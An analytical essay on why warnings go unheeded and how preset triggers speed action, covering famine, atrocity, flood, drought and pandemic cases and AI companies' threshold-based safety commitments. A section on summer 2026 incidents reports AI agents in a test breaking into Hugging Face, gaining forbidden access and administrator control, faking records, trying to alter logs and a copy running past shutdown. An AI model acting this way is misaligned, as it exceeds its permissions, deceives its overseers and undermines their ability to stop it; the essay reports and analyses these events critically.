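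*Warning about War* (2020), by Meyer, De Franco and Otto, challenges the habit of blaming the recipient when a warning goes unheeded. The book treats a warning as an attempt by an analyst, diplomat, aid worker or journalist to persuade a particular official. In this account, success depends partly on the kind of conflict, the political context and whether the official trusts the source. If that is right, two equally accurate warnings can have quite different effects, and people who issue warnings can improve the chance that officials act on them.

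For Somalia in 2011, the forecasters favoured the first explanation. Tatalovic's *Forecasters 'warned of Horn of Africa drought' last year* reports that they blamed communication problems between scientists and decision-makers. Those problems can't be the main reason, because the US aid agency, one of the largest donors, paid for the famine warning network FEWS NET. An evaluation by DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, also reports a widespread view that major donors had clear and compelling evidence at the beginning of 2011.

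Doubt probably played a part. The response grew after surveys confirmed the famine, which fits the second explanation. Chatham House, a London think tank, notes that uncertainty is greatest when the first warnings come and that donors differ in how much risk they will accept. It proposes starting with "no regret" measures, which are useful even if the crisis never comes, and tying later payments to triggers agreed in advance.

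Priorities and incentives also contributed to the delay. Aid agencies feared breaking American counter-terrorism rules if al-Shabaab seized their supplies, so some of the delay would have occurred even if everyone had believed the forecasts. Oxfam and Save the Children's *A Dangerous Delay* (2012) urged donors not to wait for certainty, and according to Circle of Blue, the two charities found that the delay tripled what donors spent. If early aid costs a third as much as late aid and makes late aid unnecessary, it is the cheaper policy whenever the chance of a crisis exceeds one in three, even without counting the lives saved. But officials still had a reason to wait, because they may have to explain the waste if they spend early on a crisis that doesn't come, while they don't have to justify sending food after a famine declaration.

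### El Fasher in 2025

El Fasher was the last major city the army held in Sudan's Darfur region. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with the army, besieged it for about 18 months. In 2024, the UN Security Council called for an end to the siege. According to The New Arab, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, later said that his office had warned of mass atrocities there for more than a year and that its warnings "were ignored". Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab followed the RSF's preparations. Mahjoub writes in *These atrocities in Sudan were entirely predictable* that the lab continuously reported them to the US State Department and members of the Security Council.

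The RSF took El-Fasher on 26 October 2025. Its fighters killed more than 6,000 people in three days, according to a UN investigation summarised in The Gentle Light's *Darfur massacre*. The Yale researchers used satellite images to identify at least 150 clusters of objects consistent with human remains (JURIST, *Yale researchers document evidence of mass killings in Sudan’s El-Fasher*, 2025). Four days after the city fell, the Security Council condemned the assault and warned of a "heightened risk of large-scale atrocities". The UN's own humanitarian chief criticised the council for not acting sooner (Massoud, *UN Security Council condemns Sudan’s RSF for 'ethnically motivated atrocities'*, 2025).

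The warnings had clearly arrived, since the council had passed a resolution about the siege. Disbelief is also a poor explanation, because confirmation of the killings didn't bring a forceful response, whereas confirmation of famine had brought money to Somalia. The remaining explanations fit much better. Just before the city fell, Washington was hosting talks involving both the Sudanese government and the RSF, and pressure on either side might have ended the talks. Western governments also wanted good relations with the United Arab Emirates, which denies accusations by UN experts and others that it has armed the RSF.

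*Heroism, horror and the pits of hell*, Briefly's summary of a news investigation, reports that State Department officials blocked an assessment that was needed to trigger an intervention, and that Britain never updated its own risk assessment during the siege. If this is right, it is strong evidence for the incentive explanation, because officials who merely doubted a warning would have less reason to stop colleagues from writing it down.

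However, protecting El Fasher would have been far harder than sending food to Somalia. It would have required troops, or enough pressure on the RSF's backers to end their support, and neither was sure to work. A government might have believed every warning and still judged that nothing it was willing to do would help. Türk insists the atrocities were preventable. That claim is most plausible for the early months of the siege, when diplomatic pressure had more time to work.

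### The disasters that did not happen

All these cases share a serious weakness as evidence. Researchers find ignored warnings by starting with a disaster and looking back, so they miss the warnings that worked. Betts himself observed that people tend not to notice disasters that don't happen.

The distortion can make both governments and experts look much worse than they are. Suppose that experts give 100 warnings, all of them correct, and that governments act on 60. They prevent the disaster in 50 of those cases and fail in ten. They ignore the other 40 warnings, so 50 disasters occur in all. A researcher who studies only the disasters will find that governments ignored the warning in 40 of 50 cases, or 80%, when they actually ignored 40% of all warnings. An evaluator who scores the experts will count the 50 prevented disasters as false alarms and report a precision of 50%, even though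 every warning was correct.

George and Holl studied missed opportunities, so their work can show how a warning fails but not how often. Meyer, De Franco and Otto deal with a related problem, hindsight, which makes past warnings look clearer and more numerous than they were. They reconstruct who warned whom and compare warnings that persuaded with warnings that did not. *Early Conflict Prevention in Ethnic Crises, 1990–98* (Öberg, Möller and Wallensteen, 2009) most directly addresses the gap in George and Holl's work. It has data on crises that turned into war and crises that did not, so researchers can compare what outsiders did in each. They still have to allow for the possibility that outsiders step in mainly where the danger is greatest, which would make useful action look harmful.

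Another approach is to check whether the intermediate steps of a forecast happened. In Somalia in 2017, the rains failed and food became scarce, as FEWS NET had expected, but famine didn't follow. When the expected causes occur, a large response follows and the harm doesn't happen, prevention is a better explanation than a false alarm. This check works only if forecasters stated the steps in advance.

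Researchers can also record warnings before they know the outcome. In July 2026, for example, the United Nations warned that another Sudanese city, El Obeid, could suffer a crisis like El Fasher's, according to Outlook India's *How Sudan's Civil War Is Following A Deadly Pattern*. A fair record of how governments respond would include that warning whether or not the city falls.

### A monitor depends on its sponsor

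FEWS NET's closeness to the US government should have helped its warnings reach funders, but it also allowed one government to shut the system down. That happened in early 2025, when the Trump administration dismantled the US aid agency. Devex's *As famine data dries up, can AI step in?* reports that the cuts also severely disrupted data-gathering for the IPC, the shared hunger scale. FEWS NET resumed work later in 2025.

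The administration was cutting foreign aid generally, so the closure need not have been an attempt to suppress the forecasts. Even a short closure can leave users without one of the year's three rounds of projections. A second system, the IPC, didn't fully solve the problem because it had relied on some of the same American support.

AI monitoring has similar weak points. The Loss of Control Observatory depends on UK government funding, and METR can study unreleased models only if the companies developing them grant access. A company that dislikes a finding could decline to renew access, and a new government could end the funding for reasons unrelated to AI.

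### Warnings inside the companies

The AI agent incidents of summer 2026 are a chance to see whether people respond better to warnings about AI. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 10 and 13 July, during a test of hacking skills. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, used mainly OpenAI's own disclosures to reconstruct what its staff had seen beforehand:

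| Date | Warning | Response | Days before the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An agent posted on a message board, and there was forbidden internet access | No shutdown | 45 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected a sweep of network ports | Staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary | 13 |
| 5 July | An alert revealed that agents had administrator-level control of an internal system | Partial fixes, then the tests resumed on 7 July | 5 |

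Pausing a test should take hours or days, so even the last alert left time to prevent the break-in. A complete shutdown was slower. OpenAI confirmed on 20 July that its models were responsible, shut down the research models on 23 July and found a last copy still running on 29 July, nine days after the confirmation. At that pace, only the first two warnings would have come early enough for a full shutdown.

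Casar (2026), a member of Congress who wrote to OpenAI about the incident, notes that investigators found agents faking records and trying to alter logs. These attempts at concealment may have made the danger look smaller than it was, but staff still received the alerts. Nguyen and colleagues therefore object to the phrase "rogue agents", which draws attention to the models and away from the managers who let the tests continue.

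It is less clear why they did. Staff may have misjudged how serious the alerts were, or they may have wanted to finish the tests. Knowing how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless would help to decide between these explanations. If the monitoring tools produced hundreds of such alerts a month, these three stand out mainly in hindsight. Press reports cited in a letter from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) describe employees struggling to keep up with the data from several tests at once, which fits this reading. It is harder to excuse treating an administrator-level compromise as a routine alert. The best evidence would be the internal discussions before the tests resumed on 7 July, and in its letter the office tells OpenAI to preserve any concerns or recommendations about additional safeguards.

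Incentives may also have discouraged staff from pressing the point. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees whom Nguyen and colleagues describe as researchers who had raised alarms about internal processes. One said they believed the reason was putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. This is one side of a dispute, but colleagues who believe it will be less willing to report the next problem.

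Decision-makers at Anthropic had no warning to act on. According to a letter from the Office of Representative Casar, the earliest of the company's incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began to review its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The delay was mostly because Anthropic had not looked for incidents, and better monitoring would have helped.

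This account leaves out any warnings that OpenAI heeded. If staff had stopped the test on 27 June, Hugging Face would probably never have appeared in the news, and some staff might have complained that the security team was overcautious. Companies may have stopped other tests in time, but outsiders can't estimate how often companies respond well unless they also publish the alerts that led them to stop.

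### What officials did

Politicians reacted quickly after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. By 31 July, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House subcommittee had asked OpenAI for a briefing, in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026). On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop similar tests until it could show that it could control them. The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that a week later, groups of 29 and 22 lawmakers sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic.

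None of these letters could compel the companies to change anything, though a company that destroys evidence risks penalties if a case reaches court. Casar called OpenAI's reply insufficient. In it, OpenAI did not say, for example, how many times its models had obtained unauthorised internet access during training or testing, or whether anyone had disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to a Senate hearing, according to the hearing's chairman (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

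OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research published an outside review the same day. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compares what they revealed with what stayed undisclosed. According to Casar, the reviewers had six days of supervised access and could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July. That period excludes the first warning, in May, and everything OpenAI did after the break-in. METR had said from the start that its review would be narrow. The Decoder explains that, for a full investigation, METR wants to run the models itself, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data.

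The binding steps came later and were mostly requests for information. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, its spokesperson confirmed (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The European Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the EU's AI law, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026).

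Two lawsuits go further. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt OpenAI's development of new models. A legal advocacy group asked a Californian court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. As of early December, no court order or new federal law appears to restrict such tests. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, set up in October, has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. That could change how they work, but Congress has passed none of the three main bills described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

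### Why the response stopped short

Disbelief explains little of this, since attorneys general, senators and representatives from both parties treated the incidents as serious within weeks. Lack of information was a bigger problem. Outside researchers, rather than OpenAI or any regulator, discovered that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. California requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but the reports stay confidential and the state will not publish its first summary until 2027 (CalMatters, 2025). Still, by August officials knew enough about the Hugging Face case to act on it.

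Lack of authority explains more. An executive order in June set up voluntary testing and stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing, so any regulation would have to come from Congress, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The attorneys general could investigate under consumer-protection laws, but these were not written with AI agents in mind. EU officials can inspect models and order changes, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). But the relevant duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an unreleased research model. The EU's strongest powers may therefore not cover the stage at which the harm occurred.

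The federal government's response to the incidents seems to reflect its priorities more than a lack of authority. On 12 June, before the incidents were public, it had suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, so it could evidently act fast when it wanted to. After the incidents, the administration said very little in public, and the president complained that lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business", The Jerusalem Post reports.

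Competition with China was the most prominent rival priority. At the Senate hearing, Gary Peters and Joni Ernst, from opposite parties, both worried that China would not slow down if the United States did. Ruben Gallego replied that a government that tightly controls the internet would be unlikely to let rogue agents operate freely. Senators also cited competition with China in opposing the June suspension. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) warns that sudden restrictions make American models look unreliable, and adds that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the break-in because American models refused to help.

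The delay may have been reasonable, since the known harm was limited, the facts were incomplete, and a law written in August might have addressed the wrong problem. Four and a half months is also short for legislation, and Somalia's donors took 11 months to provide money they already had. But governments have less time to be careful with AI, because on METR's trend the length of task that models can complete more than doubled between Hugging Face's disclosure and early December. Caution about legislation also does not justify delaying simple precautions, such as automatically pausing a test when an agent gains administrator access.

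## Money and action released by a preset trigger

With a preset trigger, people agree on a response before they know whether they will need it. One example would be a rule that automatically pauses an AI test when an agent gains administrator access. Aid agencies turned to such triggers because donors often responded late, as they did in Somalia in 2011. In this approach, which they call anticipatory action, the agencies agree in advance on the index reading that will trigger action, what the action will be and the money to pay for it. The Bangladesh Red Crescent began using the approach for monsoon floods in 2015, according to the *Anticipatory Action Framework* (2025) from OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office.

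*How Can Anticipatory Action Reach Scale and Sustainability*, a study of the UN's work in Bangladesh, notes that a trigger makes action the default. An official who wants to wait must then justify the delay. In Somalia, by contrast, officials had to justify spending money if they wanted to act early.

### From river forecast to cash in Bangladesh

In 2020, the United Nations tested the approach on the Jamuna river in northern Bangladesh. OCHA's *Anticipatory Humanitarian Action* (2020) sets out the plan, which received final approval on 26 June. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) set aside $5.34 million. The trigger had two stages, both tied to one river gauge:

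| Stage | What the forecast must show | What the trigger releases |
|---|---|---|
| Readiness | Ten days ahead, a chance above 50% that the flow will exceed 100,000 cubic metres a second for three days | Preparation, such as phoning households to check their details |
| Activation | Five days ahead, a water level above 20.35 metres | Cash, livestock feed, storage drums and health kits |

The designers based the second threshold on the damage a flood does. Hassan (2021), in *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh*, explains that people start to leave home when water covers the floor, which happens at about 20.5 metres on the gauge. The river had reached that level about once in ten years. The five-day forecast is typically wrong by 15 to 30 centimetres, so the designers lowered the threshold by 15 centimetres.

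A team led by the Bangladesh Red Crescent logged the forecasts twice a day. When a forecast met a threshold, the team alerted the agencies by email and WhatsApp, and CERF sent approval letters it had already prepared. Bank transfers would have taken too long, so the agencies had arranged to spend their own money first. If the forecasts had not met the second threshold by 31 October, the agencies would have returned any unspent money.

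The forecast met the readiness threshold on 4 July, and CERF released the money within four hours. The forecast met the activation threshold on 11 July. Three days later, the World Food Programme (WFP) sent 4,500 taka (about $53, enough for two weeks' food) to more than half of the 23,434 households it eventually paid. The river passed 20.35 metres that day and peaked on 16 July. In the 2019 floods, cash from CERF arrived 100 days after the peak.

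Moving this fast left some households out. WFP had planned to pay 55,500 households, but it had time to contract only one mobile-payment company, bKash, so those without a working bKash account got nothing.

### What the early cash achieved

The bKash restriction gave economists a comparison group. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early*, compared 6,803 households that WFP had selected for payment with 2,235 that were on the same lists but had no working bKash account. Interviewers phoned them 10 to 12 weeks after the transfers:

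| Outcome | No cash | Early cash |
|---|---|---|
| Took any action to prepare for the flood | 53% | 59% |
| Moved livestock to safety | 17% | 21% |
| Children ate at least three meals the day before | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| An adult went a whole day without eating during the flood | 29% | 11% |

Most of these effects are modest. The last is large but less reliable, because it comes from a smaller survey that asked people to recall the flood five months later. By then, the differences in children's meals and life satisfaction had disappeared, although adults in households that got the money were eating better.

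WFP did not choose the households at random, and those it paid had slightly more schooling. Among people with no schooling, the welfare effects were similar, but the effects on preparation and lost assets were no longer statistically significant. Pople and colleagues had no data from before the flood, so they can't rule out other differences between the groups.

They also compared early cash with no cash, which can't show that early cash is better than the same cash later. Christian, Dunsch and Heirman (2025) tested this directly in a randomised trial in Bangladesh and Nepal. Cash given within days of a flood improved food security and psychological well-being overall, compared with the same cash given months later.

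It is less clear whether the money must arrive before the peak. In the 2020 data, each extra day between payment and the local peak seemed to help slightly, but the effect was not statistically significant after correcting for the many outcomes tested. If paying just after a flood works as well, programmes could rely on observed river levels instead of forecasts, which produce false alarms. A World Food Programme experiment during the July 2024 floods could settle the question, because it randomised the timing of payments among three groups, one of which received cash before the peak.

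### An index that missed a drought

River height is closely tied to flood damage. Other indices are less closely tied to the harm, which creates basis risk, the chance that the trigger fails to fire when people are suffering or fires when they are not. Malawi's drought insurance is a clear example.

African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency, has an insurance company that sells drought cover to governments. Its model uses satellite rainfall estimates to calculate whether a reference crop gets enough water at each stage of growth, then estimates how many people a drought has affected. Malawi paid a premium of $4.7 million for the 2015–16 season, according to Climate Home News' *G7-backed insurance ‘too little, too late’ for Malawi drought, report finds*. The government declared an emergency in April 2016. ActionAid's *The wrong model for resilience* puts the number of people short of food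 at 6.7 million. The model's estimate was much lower, so the policy paid nothing.

The insurer then looked for the error. African Risk Capacity (2016) reports that the satellite data agreed with rain gauges on the ground, but household surveys showed that many farmers had switched to maize that ripens in 90 days, while the model assumed 120 to 140 days. The season's rainfall pattern was especially bad for the faster maize. After the insurer corrected the crop assumption, the model indicated a payout, and on 14 November the insurer announced about $8.1 million under an amended policy. That was $1.21 for each person short of food, and it arrived nine months after the emergency declaration.

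ActionAid blamed major defects in the model, the data and the process. The insurer rejected those findings and said the model had performed as expected given its inputs, according to the broadcaster VOA. Both could be right, because the calculation could be correct for a crop that most farmers did not grow. The error was discovered only because the government had its own, much higher estimate of the number of people affected. A trigger therefore needs a measure of harm that does not come from the same model. The model's assumptions also need regular updating. African Risk Capacity (2021) reports that the Malawian model by then used both 100-day and 120-day maize.

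### Bonds that paid after the virus had spread

The World Bank created its pandemic fund in 2016 because governments had been slow to pay for the response to Ebola in West Africa. In July 2017, it arranged up to $425 million of insurance through bonds and similar contracts. Investors would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met preset conditions. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) lists those for a coronavirus, all of which had to hold:

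- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began
- at least 250 cases
- at least 250 deaths in countries that borrow from the World Bank
- more than one country with at least 20 deaths
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20% of cases
- exponential growth in cases in the borrowing countries

The 12-week rule alone prevented any payment before 23 March 2020, according to Artemis, a news service on catastrophe insurance. The World Health Organization had called COVID-19 a pandemic 12 days earlier. The outbreak first met the growth condition in the week beginning 31 March, but the calculation also required data from the following week. AIR Worldwide, the independent firm responsible for the calculation, dated its report 16 April. On 27 April, the fund divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, about $3 million each on average. The transfers were not complete until 30 September.

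In the bank's defence, the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases when the outbreak met the conditions, or 0.62% of the world total. That implies a world total of about 750,000, which was the count at the end of March. By the date of AIR's report, the count was about two million. Reported cases were also a poor measure of spread in countries that could test few people. GlobalCapital's *World Bank pandemic bond should be the prototype, not the end* argues that by mid-April the virus was well advanced in many of the countries the bonds were meant to help.

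The contracts also limited the payout to the full $150 million of one class of cover and a sixth of the $275 million in the other. Donors had paid $107.2 million in premiums, so they got back 1.8 times what they had spent. That is a good return on insurance, but the fund was designed to be fast, and by that standard the result was poor. The World Bank let the cover lapse in July 2020.

Strict conditions kept premiums down, because investors would have demanded more to cover smaller or more frequent outbreaks. The waiting period was the least suitable condition for a disease that spreads exponentially. If cases double every week, they grow about 4,000-fold in 12 weeks.

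### The same trigger with a different source

The loss of a data source could have changed a drought trigger in Somalia without anyone altering its wording. The Somali Red Crescent's drought plan combines a rainfall index with hunger projections from FEWS NET. The plan was activated in January 2025, just as the freeze on American aid shut FEWS NET down, according to Anticipation Hub's *Food insecurity data for anticipatory action*. The partners had to consider whether the IPC's projections could replace those from FEWS NET.

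The choice between the two sources affects how often a trigger fires, just as the choice of threshold does, even though the sources share a scale and Seyffer and colleagues found them about equally accurate. An "Emergency" (Phase 4) trigger would have fired considerably more often on FEWS NET data than on IPC data, according to HeiGIT's *New Paper*, a summary from the researchers' institute. Suppose that FEWS NET projects Phase 4 or worse for a district in 25% of months and the IPC in 5%, which is within the range for some Somali districts. Over ten years, the trigger condition would hold in 30 months with FEWS NET and in six with the IPC.

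An agency that has to switch data sources can recalibrate its trigger using past data from both. It would count how often the old trigger would have fired, then choose a threshold on the new source that would have fired about as often. It would also need to compare the dates, because two triggers can fire equally often but in different months.

Seyffer and colleagues found the largest errors towards the end of major droughts or just after them, when analysts expected the hardship to last longer than it did. A trigger that uses these projections is therefore most likely to release money needlessly when a crisis is already easing.

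### One index or several

Combining indices changes how a trigger fails. Suppose that a disaster happens in one year out of ten. Two indices each catch 80% of disasters and each give a false alarm in 20% of quiet years, and their errors are independent:

| Rule | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One index | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| Both must cross their thresholds | 64% | 4% | 64% |
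| Either is enough | 96% | 36% | 23% |

The Somali drought plan releases money only when both of its indices reach their trigger levels, because a dry season does not always cause hunger and hunger often has other causes. The pandemic bonds required six conditions at once, so the last condition to be met determined the date of payment. In Malawi, a rule that accepted either the existing trigger or a separate estimate of hunger might have released money months earlier.

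A single index seems to be enough when it is physically close to the harm. In Bangladesh, the forecast on 11 July listed 133 local areas where damage would exceed the set limit, and the official flood map for 15 July showed 129. The match was looser within districts. In Kurigram, for example, the forecast listed 24 areas and the map showed 41. Even so, 81% of surveyed aid recipients said the floods had affected them severely, and another 18% said slightly.

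### Staged triggers and cheap first steps

A staged trigger uses an early, uncertain forecast for cheap preparations and a later, better one for the expensive action. Hassan checked how the two Bangladeshi stages would have worked together since 1987:

| | River passed the activation level | River stayed below it |
|---|---|---|
| **Readiness alarm** | 2 floods (1988, 2019) | 3 years (1995, 2003, 2004) |
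| **No readiness alarm** | 3 floods (2013, 2016, 2017) | – |

The readiness stage had precision and recall of 40% each. With only five cases behind each figure, the true values could be from about 5% to 85%. That precision is good enough for phone calls and checks on payment accounts, which cost little if the flood doesn't come. The low recall is more serious, because three of the five floods would have arrived without the preparation period. The plan allowed for this by letting the activation trigger release the money on its own. But the Red Cross needed the full ten days to reach its share of 6,000 households, so it would not have reached them all in time.

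Planners can also choose a main action that wastes little if the alarm is false. Pople and colleagues point out that cash sent to very poor families does some good even if no flood comes. They did not measure that benefit, but the argument is plausible. It would not apply to an action such as evacuating a town.

### Who computes the trigger, and who can overrule it

The people who calculate a trigger often have an interest in the result. The Bangladesh Red Crescent led the team that monitored the forecasts and also received some of the money. The forecasts came from a government centre and an international flood model, which limited how much the Red Crescent could exaggerate. The World Bank had an independent firm do the calculation, which protected investors and donors from each other, although the fixed calculation period added about two weeks. None of these cases shows anyone manipulating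 a trigger, so the argument for independent calculation is based more on incentives than on evidence.

Even a numerical trigger leaves room for judgement. The written Bangladeshi plan sets no minimum duration for its activation trigger, but Hassan reports that the first flood wave, which rose above 20.35 metres on 29 June and stayed there for 39 hours, did not count because the rule required a predicted duration of 72 hours. This reading was probably fortunate, because the plan guaranteed only one automatic payout in two years and the July wave was higher and lasted four times as long.

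Someone must also revise the threshold. The designers meant the 20.35-metre threshold to single out floods that come about once in ten years, but four of the five annual floods from 2016 to 2020 exceeded it. Hassan suggests changes in the riverbed or the climate as possible causes. A trigger that fires almost every year would soon use up money intended for exceptional disasters.

The best evidence for human discretion comes from the World Bank's own fund. Its bonds paid nothing for Ebola in 2019, but a steering body could decide to release money from a separate pot of cash, which provided $61.4 million for two Ebola outbreaks in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018 and 2019. People seem to have used some discretion in Somalia too. The international Red Cross federation (IFRC) approved early action there on 29 January, when the rainfall index was only "approaching critical thresholds"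 (IFRC, 2025).

In all these cases, discretion helped by releasing money that a strict rule would have withheld. Letting officials block payment after the trigger has fired is riskier, because it brings back the delays the trigger was meant to prevent. A sensible compromise would let officials act without the trigger but allow them to stop an automatic payment only for a narrow reason stated in advance, such as a faulty gauge.

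### Money needs a plan

Of the design choices, arranging funding beforehand most clearly affects speed. When the Bangladeshi framework was activated again on 4 July 2024, CERF allocated $6.2 million within 16 minutes, according to South Asia Times' *Early Warning*, and the agencies and their partners reached about 430,000 people.

But money arranged in advance can still arrive late if its recipients and uses have not been approved. The World Bank had its insurance in place for almost three years before the pandemic, yet the last transfers came five and a half months after the trigger, because the fund still had to decide which countries and agencies would get what. Malawi's insurer likewise held back the payout until it had approved the government's spending plan. CERF was faster because it had already approved the recipients, amounts and activities.

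In Somalia, money allocated in advance let work start early but could not solve every problem. The Red Cross federation had allocated 530,533 Swiss francs in August 2024, according to IFRC's *Somalia* (2025), so the Somali Red Crescent could start work soon after early action was approved in January. An ordinary emergency operation for the drought, with 984,393 francs, began 12 weeks after that approval, on 23 April (IFRC's *Somalia_Drought*, 2025). Even with the early money, a borehole could not be repaired because the spare parts were unavailable.

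## AI safety commitments tied to thresholds

AI companies have made promises that work much like the aid agencies' triggers. In an if-then commitment, a company promises to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated capability, and to delay work if they aren't. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, argued for such promises in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment. His main example was a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The company would have to make sure users couldn't easily get that help.

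Threshold commitments appeal partly because people who disagree about the risk can accept the same rule. Someone who thinks no model will ever have the capability expects never to have to act on the promise, while someone who expects it next year gets a safeguard. They only have to agree on a capability that testers can look for, not on the probability of a catastrophe. But once the capability arrives, they may disagree again about how dangerous it is, just as the safeguards start to cost money.

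Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The policies typically name dangerous capabilities, mainly in biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI research, and describe how the company will test for them. They also set out safeguards against misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Most describe when the company would hold a model back.

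### The first threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Under the original text, as quoted by PC Gamer, this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if progress outpaced the company's ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it had a better idea of what such models could do.

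After a year, Anthropic reported several shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. The policy had also required a sixfold safety margin so that tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous, but the tests in one domain weren't designed to establish that margin. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because evaluators could not yet predict so precisely how close a model was to a threshold. It also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six.

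Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons, but could not rule this out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. They included classifiers, programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous content. The company says the policy led it to develop these classifiers, and that it could run them at reasonable cost. This is the best evidence that an if-then commitment can change a company's behavior, because Anthropic had prepared safeguards in advance and used them when it was unsure whether the threshold had been crossed.

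Anthropic narrowed the security standard eight days before it took effect, removing the requirement to protect against sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but the change did not need approval from anyone outside the company.

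### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) replaced the general promise to pause. It separated the company's own plans, which apply regardless of what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and a risk report every three to six months. Outsiders must review a report if it leaves out important information and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

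PC Gamer reported that the pause commitment was gone. More precisely, Anthropic still promises to delay work, but only under certain conditions concerning its competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
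| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard that it could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these promises requires a delay when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which may be the most dangerous case. The second condition is also hard to meet. With four such competitors and an independent 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each, Anthropic would have evidence about all four only 41% of the time. Anthropic may carry on if it is unsure about its competitors, whereas agencies under the Bangladeshi flood plan act once the forecast crosses the threshold.

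The roadmap has produced some results. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding more ways around its biological and chemical safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find flaws. It had "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal on 6 October, after building an automated system and comparing it with bounties run between April and September. A public goal with a date and a comparison is much easier to check than a promise to act responsibly. But Anthropic chose the goal and graded the result, and meeting it didn't require the company to hold back a product.

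### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's first reason was what it calls a "zone of ambiguity", in which tests show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, its models approached thresholds without clearly passing them, and because the company was itself uncertain, it had only a weak case to present to others.

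Ambiguity about whether a model has crossed a threshold matters less when a safeguard is cheap. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the model has crossed it, and that an effective safeguard would then avoid a loss of 100 units. The expected benefit is 40 units, so under the cost-loss rule a classifier that costs one unit is worth using and a pause that costs 60 is not. The ambiguity therefore didn't prevent Anthropic from applying ASL-3 in 2025, but it would make a long pause much harder to justify.

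The second reason was that governments had acted slowly. Anthropic says that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that US federal discussions about safety had made little progress.

The third was that no company could provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a report from the research institute RAND that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

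This third reason is weaker than it looks, because the company originally promised to stop in exactly this case, when safeguards could not keep up. Anthropic must also argue that stopping on its own would make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would then set the pace. Quartz (2026) reports that in June the company also called for any slowdown to cover several leading developers in several countries, each able to verify that the others had stopped. It noted that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

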